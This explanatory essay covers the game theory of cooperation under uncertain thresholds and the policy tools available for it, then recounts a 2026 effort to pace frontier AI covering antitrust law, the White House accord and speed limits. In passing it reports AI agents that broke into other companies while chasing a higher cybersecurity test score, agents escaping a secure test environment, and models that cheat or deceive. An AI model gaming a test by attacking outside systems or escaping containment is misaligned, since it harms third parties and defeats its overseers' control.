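In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested whether fear of a catastrophe could make penalties unnecessary. They put 400 students in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips for the group at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid each member of the group €0.05, but everyone lost €15 if the group bought too few. Before buying, the students proposed a group total and pledged their own share, but the pledges weren't binding.

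When players knew that the threshold was 150 chips, eight of the ten groups reached it. In each of the other two, one player bought far less than promised. When players knew the threshold but the loss from missing it could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups succeeded. Cooperation collapsed when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. Players proposed 166 chips on average, pledged 158 and bought 77. Of the 20 groups with an uncertain threshold, 16 bought so few chips that the loss was certain, and the other four left at least an 80 per cent chance of the loss and then incurred it.

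In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) studied a game in which players contribute €1 chips to reach a threshold and avoid a loss. A player who keeps one chip saves €1 but gives up €0.05. If the group would otherwise have just enough chips to reach a known threshold, that player also loses €15. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, keeping one chip raises the risk of that loss by only one percentage point, which costs €0.15 on average. Every player has the same reason to keep chips, so the group falls far short. Barrett and Dannenberg compared five ranges and calculated that cooperation should fail once the range is wider than 15.8 chips.

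| Threshold | Expected gain from holding back one €1 chip | Groups that made sure of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | −€14.05 | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | −€0.55 | 4 of 10 |
| 140 to 160 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 |
| 135 to 165 | €0.45 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 |

The break came where the theory predicted. However, the players were students playing one round for small sums, whereas governments can watch one another for years and respond. Real parties also face a harder problem in one respect, because nobody tells them the range in which the threshold lies. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* found that groups did particularly badly when they did not know the probabilities either, though early signals of willingness and fair sharing helped. An uncertain threshold is still better than none, according to a review of such experiments in *Threshold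 uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*.

AI developers do not know at what level of capability a system would escape control. Each additional step brings a definite profit and only slightly raises the chance of disaster, so a developer may take it even while agreeing that the danger is real. Better measurement may not change this until it is very precise. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, narrowing the range of possible thresholds from 100 chips to 20 would leave the incentive to withhold contributions in place, while narrowing it from 20 to 10 would remove it. They also warn that signs of an approaching threshold can be false or come too late.

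A larger loss can sustain cooperation even when the threshold is uncertain. With the threshold somewhere between 100 and 200, a loss of €95 instead of €15 would have been enough to make full cooperation an equilibrium. Developers who think a disaster would kill everyone may therefore hold back without knowing where the danger begins, but those who expect a modest loss won't. Governments can also penalise anyone who crosses a definite legal limit, which everybody can know even if it is set in the wrong place.

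### What each tool repairs

Trade penalties are one of several ways to change the payoffs, and each deals with a different cause of failure.

| Tool | What it repairs | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Trade penalties | Free riding by outsiders | Secret cheating by members |
| Side payments | Refusal by countries or industries that would lose from the rule | Free riding among those who should pay |
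| Participation thresholds | Fear of being the only one to act | The temptation to stay out once others have joined |
| Liability | A company's neglect of the harm it does to others | Harm too large to pay for, and rivals abroad |
| Shared access to benefits | Racing for a prize that the winner would keep | Doubt that the winner will share |

Some of these tools create new problems. A participation threshold set too high gives each reluctant party a veto. Payments to an industry can weaken its lobbying, but they also reward other industries for threatening to resist. Penalties for breaking a treaty encourage negotiators to weaken its requirements so that no party has to pay.

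Liability works well when accidents are frequent enough to insure. Since the 1970s, treaties have made oil tanker owners liable for spills whether or not they were careless, and have required those carrying larger cargoes to insure against that liability. Oil importers pay into a fund for damage above the owner's liability limit. AI could cause harm that no owner, insurer or fund could cover.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts add punitive damages in smaller cases to account for the risk of disasters too large for a company to pay for. Suppose a system has a 10 per cent chance of causing a $50 million accident and a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The disaster adds $100 million to the expected harm, but a company that could never pay $10 trillion will ignore most of that. Adding $1 billion to the award for the smaller accident would raise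 the company's expected damages by the same $100 million. But a jury would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that had not happened. The US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the actual harm, and here they would be twenty times.

### A club for AI

Several proposals would use access to chips, markets or models to hold an AI agreement together. In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international body that would certify countries whose AI regulation met a common standard. Certified countries would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries, or to sell them specialised chips. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024) adds a reward by having members share the benefits of their frontier AI widely. Members would also regulate that AI and act together to stop outsiders from undercutting them.

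A handful of companies in a few allied countries make the most advanced chips, so withholding chips could serve as a penalty. Sharing benefits would also directly reduce the pressure to race. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams take more care when they mind losing less, and a country would mind losing less if it expected to receive the winner's medicines and software anyway.

The penalty for staying outside the club may weaken over time. Suppose a state expects to gain 20 from developing AI without the club's limits, but would lose 30 without foreign chips. It does better inside. Once its own factories can replace half of those chips, it loses only 15 by staying out and does better outside. The Montreal Protocol's threat grew as more countries joined, whereas a chip ban gives outsiders a reason to build their own industry. China has been building its own since the United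 States began restricting chip sales in 2022. Smuggling and models that anyone can download weaken the penalty further.

Members also have to keep enforcing a ban that costs them sales. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that gave 18 partners nearly unrestricted access to American chips and limited access for most other countries. The Trump administration announced in May that it would scrap the rule, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. That December, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China if the government received a quarter of the revenue. These reversals show how quickly one government can withdraw the penalty on which a safety club would depend. The January rule did not test such a club, however, because its conditions for other countries concerned security against theft and diversion more than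 restraint.

The club might also speed up the race it was meant to slow. In a 2024 essay, Dario Amodei proposed that democracies use their lead in chips to gain a decisive advantage over their rivals, and share AI's benefits with countries that supported them. A rival cut off from chips could reasonably assume that any AI club was carrying out that plan, whatever its safety rules. Defenders can answer that an open club admits any country that meets its standard, as the Montreal Protocol did, but this is believable only if China could join on the same terms as an American ally and receive the same chips.

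Sharing is risky when the benefit and the hazard come from the same technology. The American "Atoms for Peace" programme of the 1950s gave countries help with civilian nuclear power in exchange for promises of peaceful use. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. An AI club could reduce this risk by letting members use a model without giving them its weights, though they would then depend on the host country to keep the service running.

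The proposals seem most useful for bringing in countries that depend on others for chips, after the main producers have agreed to limit themselves. The United States, Japan and the main European producers joined the Montreal Protocol early, and together they controlled most of the trade that outsiders stood to lose. An AI club without either the United States or China would lack that control. DuPont could also sell its customers another refrigerant, but nobody has yet offered AI companies a safer product that would earn them as much as the one they would have to delay.

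## The 2026 attempt to slow frontier AI

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a halt if the laboratories would not. Tens of thousands of people signed. Felstead (2026) writes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that no laboratory paused, because none could be confident that the others would follow.

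That April, OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he criticised the letter as short on technical detail. In May, Google announced that it was already training Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched a rival AI company in July, before the six months were over.

Apart from the lack of trust, the letter was weak because it did not define "more powerful" or name anyone to check compliance. Anthropic's Dario Amodei later objected that the laboratories would not have known what to do with the time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he compares safety research on 2023 models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn much more from current models because they act on their own and sometimes cheat or deceive.

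### From a staff statement to a three-step plan

By June 2026 Anthropic was publicly discussing a halt. Its research institute published an essay on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human help. Felstead quotes Anthropic as saying it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

Then a group of OpenAI's AI agents, trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, broke into other companies including Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

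In late July, staff at the leading laboratories published *Pacing the frontier*, a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They wrote that the world lacked the tools to pace progress deliberately, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Fortune (2026) reports that they did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Amodei signed the statement. One of the criticisms listed by the AI Daily Brief was that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could stop itself.

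The US government had just slowed some of that work. According to Fortune, Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks that summer to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The companies did not need to trust one another, because the government compelled them. But the restrictions limited who could use finished models, and the companies could keep training new ones.

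Amodei published his plan on 12 September. His reasons were that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer and that the Hugging Face incident had shown what badly aligned agents might do. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed slowing the growth of capabilities, without halting it, in three steps that companies and governments could take in any order.

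| Step | What it involves | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outside experts work inside each company with access like an employee's, check its safety practices and report incidents | One company at a time |
| Democratic coordination | Companies in democracies set common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress | Rival companies, with government support |
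| Global coordination | Democracies seek agreements with authoritarian states | The United States, China and others |

He committed Anthropic to the first step immediately. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes how he divided the third step by difficulty. The easiest part was a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A duty to test models before release would be harder to agree on, and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement would be harder still.

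Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, all responded favourably that day. Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too. Their endorsements were unusually strong because all three men could commit their companies. But they had not yet agreed on what pace would be too fast.

### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Amodei wrote that the companies would need the American government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". He was worried about antitrust law, which protects customers from rival companies that agree not to compete.

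The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. But they treat a few kinds, typically deals to fix prices or limit output, as illegal per se, which means they condemn them without hearing any justification. Felstead thinks a court might put a joint pause in this category, since the companies would be agreeing not to develop or sell products.

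A safety motive might not help even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that forbade its members to compete on price. The association had argued that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous structures. The court held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and that an industry could not escape that decision by arguing that competition was dangerous.

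Judges have reason to be strict, because an agreement to hold back a technology for the public's sake can look, from outside, much like one to hold it back for profit. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using a joint research programme as cover for a years-long agreement not to compete in developing pollution controls. The companies settled without admitting the allegation.

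Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme in which a developer whose model fails a danger test stops work, and other developers stop work on similar models. Felstead compares several forms of this scheme.

| Form of the pause | Legal risk | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement | Rivals may carry on |
| Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who can trigger pauses | Moderate, because one company's failure still stops another's work | A court may see one joint agreement behind the contracts |
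| The companies sign an agreement with one another | High | It may be illegal per se |

The law therefore discourages the features that would make a pause dependable. A written commitment, a duty to notify rivals, inspections and penalties for cheating would help the companies trust one another, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

The first lawsuit came on 18 September, when four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Musk's SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California on behalf of all paying subscribers. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, sets out their argument. The plaintiffs say the companies made a deal, mostly through their public statements of 12 September, after preparing for it in July. They argue that subscribers get less for their money if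 rivals agree to progress more slowly than they would under competition. They accept that each company may slow down by itself, and that all of them may ask for regulation or an antitrust exemption, but they object to the companies replacing individual responsibility with a private agreement.

To win, the plaintiffs have to prove that there was an agreement and that subscribers lost something. Companies may lawfully follow one another's public moves, and praising an essay falls short of promising to obey a limit. But the July statement and Amodei's essay are both written evidence that people at rival companies wanted to slow down together.

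Even a weak antitrust case can deter a company. A successful plaintiff receives three times the damages, and any one defendant may have to pay the whole sum. Suppose 50 million subscribers each lost $2 a month for a year. The damages would be $1.2 billion, or $3.6 billion after tripling. A company that put its chance of losing at 10 per cent would face an expected cost of up to $360 million, before legal fees.

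### Exemption, guidance or a law

Several remedies were available, and they differed in whom they would protect the companies from. The Justice Department can issue a business review letter stating whether it intends to challenge a plan. In April 2020 the department took only days to approve cooperation between medical suppliers during the pandemic, but that cooperation was meant to increase supply, and a pacing agreement would reduce it. The department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which share enforcement of antitrust law, could also issue general guidance. Congress could go further and create a safe harbour. An earlier Lawfare essay suggested modelling it on the exemption for companies that share information about cyberattacks.

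A letter or waiver from the agencies would have protected the companies from the agencies themselves, but not from lawsuits by state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. So the September lawsuit could have gone ahead even if Amodei had received his waiver, unless Congress had also acted. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law requiring developers to stop at set thresholds, because companies that obey the law are not conspiring. Such a law would also bind companies that never wanted to slow down.

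The administration disliked the idea from the start. On 15 September Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that asked for regulations and an antitrust exemption together (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). In his view, regulations would keep new competitors out and the exemption would let existing ones cooperate. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who has often criticised technology companies, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

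The companies nevertheless approached Congress and federal regulators. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes their request as a broad exemption, though Amodei had described it differently in September. As the headline indicates, the administration saw the request as an attempt to keep rivals out.

Antitrust specialists objected more to the method than to the aim. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published the views of experts the Chamber had chosen. Most opposed an exemption, but many wanted the agencies to issue guidance or promptly answer requests for review letters. One warned against even letting the agencies weigh safety against competition, because companies would soon ask them to weigh other social goals too. Another preferred direct government regulation of frontier AI. The Chamber is a business lobby, so its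 panel may not represent the profession.

### The accord and the November plan

President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy". On 29 September he offered the companies something else. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia, together with OpenAI's president, joined him in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers:

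- controls to monitor what models can do and how they behave, in training and in use;
- an internal team to check that those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board to oversee the rest.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord created no legal duties and did not limit the speed of development, though Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as a sign that the companies were taking responsibility.

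*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Amodei also announced interim measures for Anthropic. According to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and will delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The law would require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

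On 3 December the White House set deadlines for the accord. The six companies are to form their internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls, which the auditors might apply, are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the hiring deadline.

### Which proposals succeeded

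The proposals had fared very differently by early December.

| Proposal | Result | Can one company do it alone? | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Under way at Anthropic and OpenAI | Yes | Yes, since the evaluators can report |
| Delays to a company's own models | Several carried out | Yes | Partly |
| Internal controls and outside audits | Promised, with dates | Yes, but six promised together | Partly, depending on what auditors publish |
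| Joint limits on speed | Not agreed | No | Only with access to each company |
| A deal with China on the pace of AI | Not agreed | No | Not yet |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six people from METR had received access like an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

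Amodei explains such imitation as a "race to the top". He says that when a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies soon become more interested in the practice, so competition for staff rewards caution. But both companies also had recent security incidents to explain and were seeking investors. Competition for staff may reward only practices that require little sacrifice, since a recruit who values outside evaluators may also value working on the most capable model.

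A simpler explanation for the delays is that a company has its own reasons to avoid releasing agents that attack other businesses. OpenAI paused training after the July breach and again in September, when agents escaped from a secure test environment a second time, as Fortune reported on 26 September. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

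Anthropic's six-week delay is better evidence of restraint, because the company was not reported to be repairing a particular fault. But Anthropic was also best placed to delay. Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race at the time of the first essay. Investors do not seem to have been alarmed, since its shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the November announcement, though one morning's trading cannot show what the delay will cost.

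The accord went further than the companies' earlier voluntary commitments in one respect, because it called for outside auditors and board committees, which are harder to ignore than a published policy. Few of its terms would make a company give up a product. It also needed no antitrust exemption, because a company that checks its own models is not restricting output. Shallow agreements of this kind usually attract wide participation, as they did in climate policy.

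The immediate cause of the failure of joint limits was that the companies could not safely agree to them without government approval, which the government refused to give. They needed an agreement because they were racing each other. Anthropic chose 14 days for itself but wants 60 to 90 for everyone, so it is willing to do alone about a sixth to a quarter of what it would like all companies to do together. That gap might also exist partly because 14 days is an easy way to show good faith.

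Lobbying explains the outcome less well than it did for California's law, because this time the leading companies asked for restraint and did not get it. But the industry was still divided. OpenAI's president, who signed the accord, was also one of the largest donors to the political network that campaigned for light regulation.

Verification has hardly been tested. Embedded evaluators could tell companies whether their rivals were keeping to a limit, which makes pacing easier to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model. They could not monitor Chinese laboratories that had not let them in, but talks between the American and Chinese governments have not advanced far enough for inspection to be the obstacle. Amodei credits the White House with steps towards an incident hotline during President Xi's state visit in September. The Star reported on 2 October that President Trump had turned down wider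 cooperation (*Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). The two leaders' November understanding on military decisions did not concern the speed of AI development.

Embedded evaluators require little sacrifice, are unilateral and are easy to check. The delays suggest that a step can succeed without being easy to check, because outsiders can hardly tell when a company would otherwise have started a training run. Being unilateral seems to matter more, but part of that advantage comes from how we count. A unilateral step counts as carried out if at least one company takes it, whereas a joint limit requires every company. If each of five companies independently has an even chance of being willing to take some step, the chance that at least one takes it is 97 per cent, while the chance that all five do is 3 per cent. One company's delay also slows the frontier much less than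 a limit on all five would.

### What exactly should slow down?

An agreement on speed needs a way to measure it. The 2023 letter used GPT-4 as its limit but gave no way to compare other models with it. Pretraining loss is a more exact candidate, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have published measures of it.

Pretraining is the first and usually the longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text. The model's loss measures how badly it predicts. If the model gives the correct next piece a probability *p*, the loss on that piece is −ln *p*, and the overall loss is the average over many pieces. A model that typically gives the correct piece a probability of 12.5 per cent has a loss of about 2.08, and one that gives it 25 per cent has a loss of about 1.39.

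A limit on loss has an advantage over a limit on computing power, because better algorithms should also lower loss. Loss also falls fairly predictably as computing power grows. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI, including Amodei and others who later founded Anthropic, found that it fell by about 11 per cent for every tenfold increase in computing power.

That relationship also makes a limit very sensitive to small errors. If it held exactly, a rule that let the loss fall by 5 per cent a year would allow computing to grow 2.8-fold a year, or algorithms to improve by an equivalent amount. A 10 per cent limit would allow 8.2-fold growth. Evaluators would also have to use the same secret test text for every company, since the loss depends on the text and a model can memorise text it has seen.

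The larger problem is that much of a model's ability now comes from training done after pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that reinforcement learning alone had raised a model's score on a mathematics competition from 15.6 to 71 per cent. The model's pretraining, and therefore its pretraining loss, had not changed.

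A company that reached a limit on pretraining loss could move its chips and researchers to reinforcement learning. It would comply with the limit while its models kept improving, perhaps in the skills that matter most for agents. The same doubt applies to Anthropic's delay, because postponing the next model's pretraining does not by itself stop a company from improving its current model.

Amodei compares pacing to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side its deterrent. Those treaties had the same difficulty, because after the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of missile launchers in 1972, both fitted more warheads to each missile.

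A waiting period avoids the need to measure capability. It limits how soon each model can help build the next, regardless of how the company trained it. Suppose no work on the next model can begin during the wait, and building a model then takes the number of days in the first column.

| Days to build a model | Models a year, no wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
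| 90 | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 30 | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 36.5 | 15.2 | 5.2 | 3.7 |

The wait makes little difference while models take months to build, but it would matter a great deal if AI reduced that time to days. A 90-day wait would limit companies to about four generations of models a year, while a 14-day wait would allow up to 26. In practice, a wait would slow companies less than the table shows, because they could keep working with the previous model and could disagree about when an updated model counts as a new one. An evaluator inside the company could handle such cases better than a fixed rule, but only if the company had agreed to accept the evaluator's judgement.

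### The case against slowing down

The administration's main objection is that China would not slow down. Suppose American companies are six months ahead, and a slowdown delays them by a year in reaching some dangerous level of capability. If Chinese companies continue at the same speed, they will reach it six months before the Americans. Amodei hoped to gain "an extra year or two", but American companies with a six-month lead could delay by only six months before losing it.

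He replies that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage, and he wants to keep the export controls that limit China's supply of chips. Chinese companies might also slow down somewhat if they had fewer American advances to copy. This argument depends on how large the lead is and how much of China's progress comes from copying. It is strongest for a short delay, but a short delay also gives safety researchers the least extra time.

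Delay would also cause deaths if AI is as useful as its makers expect. Amodei himself thinks it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Cancer kills about ten million people a year. If AI could prevent half of those deaths, a one-year delay would result in five million more deaths. The delay would be worthwhile only if it reduced the chance of a disaster that would kill a billion people by more than half a percentage point. Someone who thinks the danger is remote, or that safety researchers would waste the year, can reasonably oppose the delay. However, slowing AI that builds AI need not delay medical uses of existing models, so the number of deaths could be much smaller.

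Other opponents think the plan would protect the companies that proposed it. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. If the leading companies slow down together, each can keep its position while spending less on competing. This would work less well if newcomers stayed outside the agreement, because they could catch up. Ferguson's worry is therefore most serious when the companies get both things he mentioned, an exemption for themselves and rules that are expensive for everyone else.

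Many critics do not trust the companies to police themselves. On the day of the accord, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began attacking outside systems. Lina Khan, who led the FTC under President Biden, called self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure", according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but denies that Amodei should be the one to set the pace.

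Trump wants companies to police themselves and move quickly, whereas Khan wants Congress to regulate them. Both therefore oppose a private agreement between the companies, which helps explain why so few politicians defended one.

### The case that the plan asks too little

Amodei's plan seems too weak to some people who fear AI more than he does. He rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, and says Anthropic would stop only if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the July statement, compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said that survival depended on slowing it. Others wanted a company or the United States to stop first and see who followed.

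The steps taken so far are small enough to support their complaint. In September Amodei thought agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. Only one company has promised six weeks, which is about 12 per cent of the shorter extension he hoped for. The outside evaluators can report a danger, but the accord does not let them stop a training run, so a company can continue if its directors disagree with them.

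Amodei's defenders can answer that larger steps depend on these small ones. Companies will not accept a binding limit on speed until someone can check it, and evaluators who already work inside the laboratories could check it sooner than a new agency could. That is a good reason to begin with evaluators, but it doesn't show that the later steps will follow. In its first few months, the effort has done more to advance evaluation than to slow development.

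### What could still change

The six companies should have hired their auditors by the end of December, and they should have minimum standards for internal controls a month later. Those standards could require a company to hold back a model that fails, or only to record the failure. Anthropic's delay runs until January at the earliest. If a rival announces a similar delay, that will be the first evidence that one company's slowdown can lead to another's.

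The law is also unsettled. The Justice Department and the FTC have been consulting on new guidance for cooperation between competitors, and could explain which safety agreements they would judge under the rule of reason. The court in the subscribers' lawsuit could decide whether public endorsements of a slowdown amount to an agreement. Congress, with its new Democratic majority, could settle the matter by passing a law like the one Amodei outlined, but the president has opposed such rules.

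A law or a clear exemption would also help show what has been holding the companies back. If antitrust law was the main obstacle, they should agree on a limit soon after it is removed. If they instead argue over the number of days, the measure of progress or the threat from China, the race itself was probably the larger obstacle.
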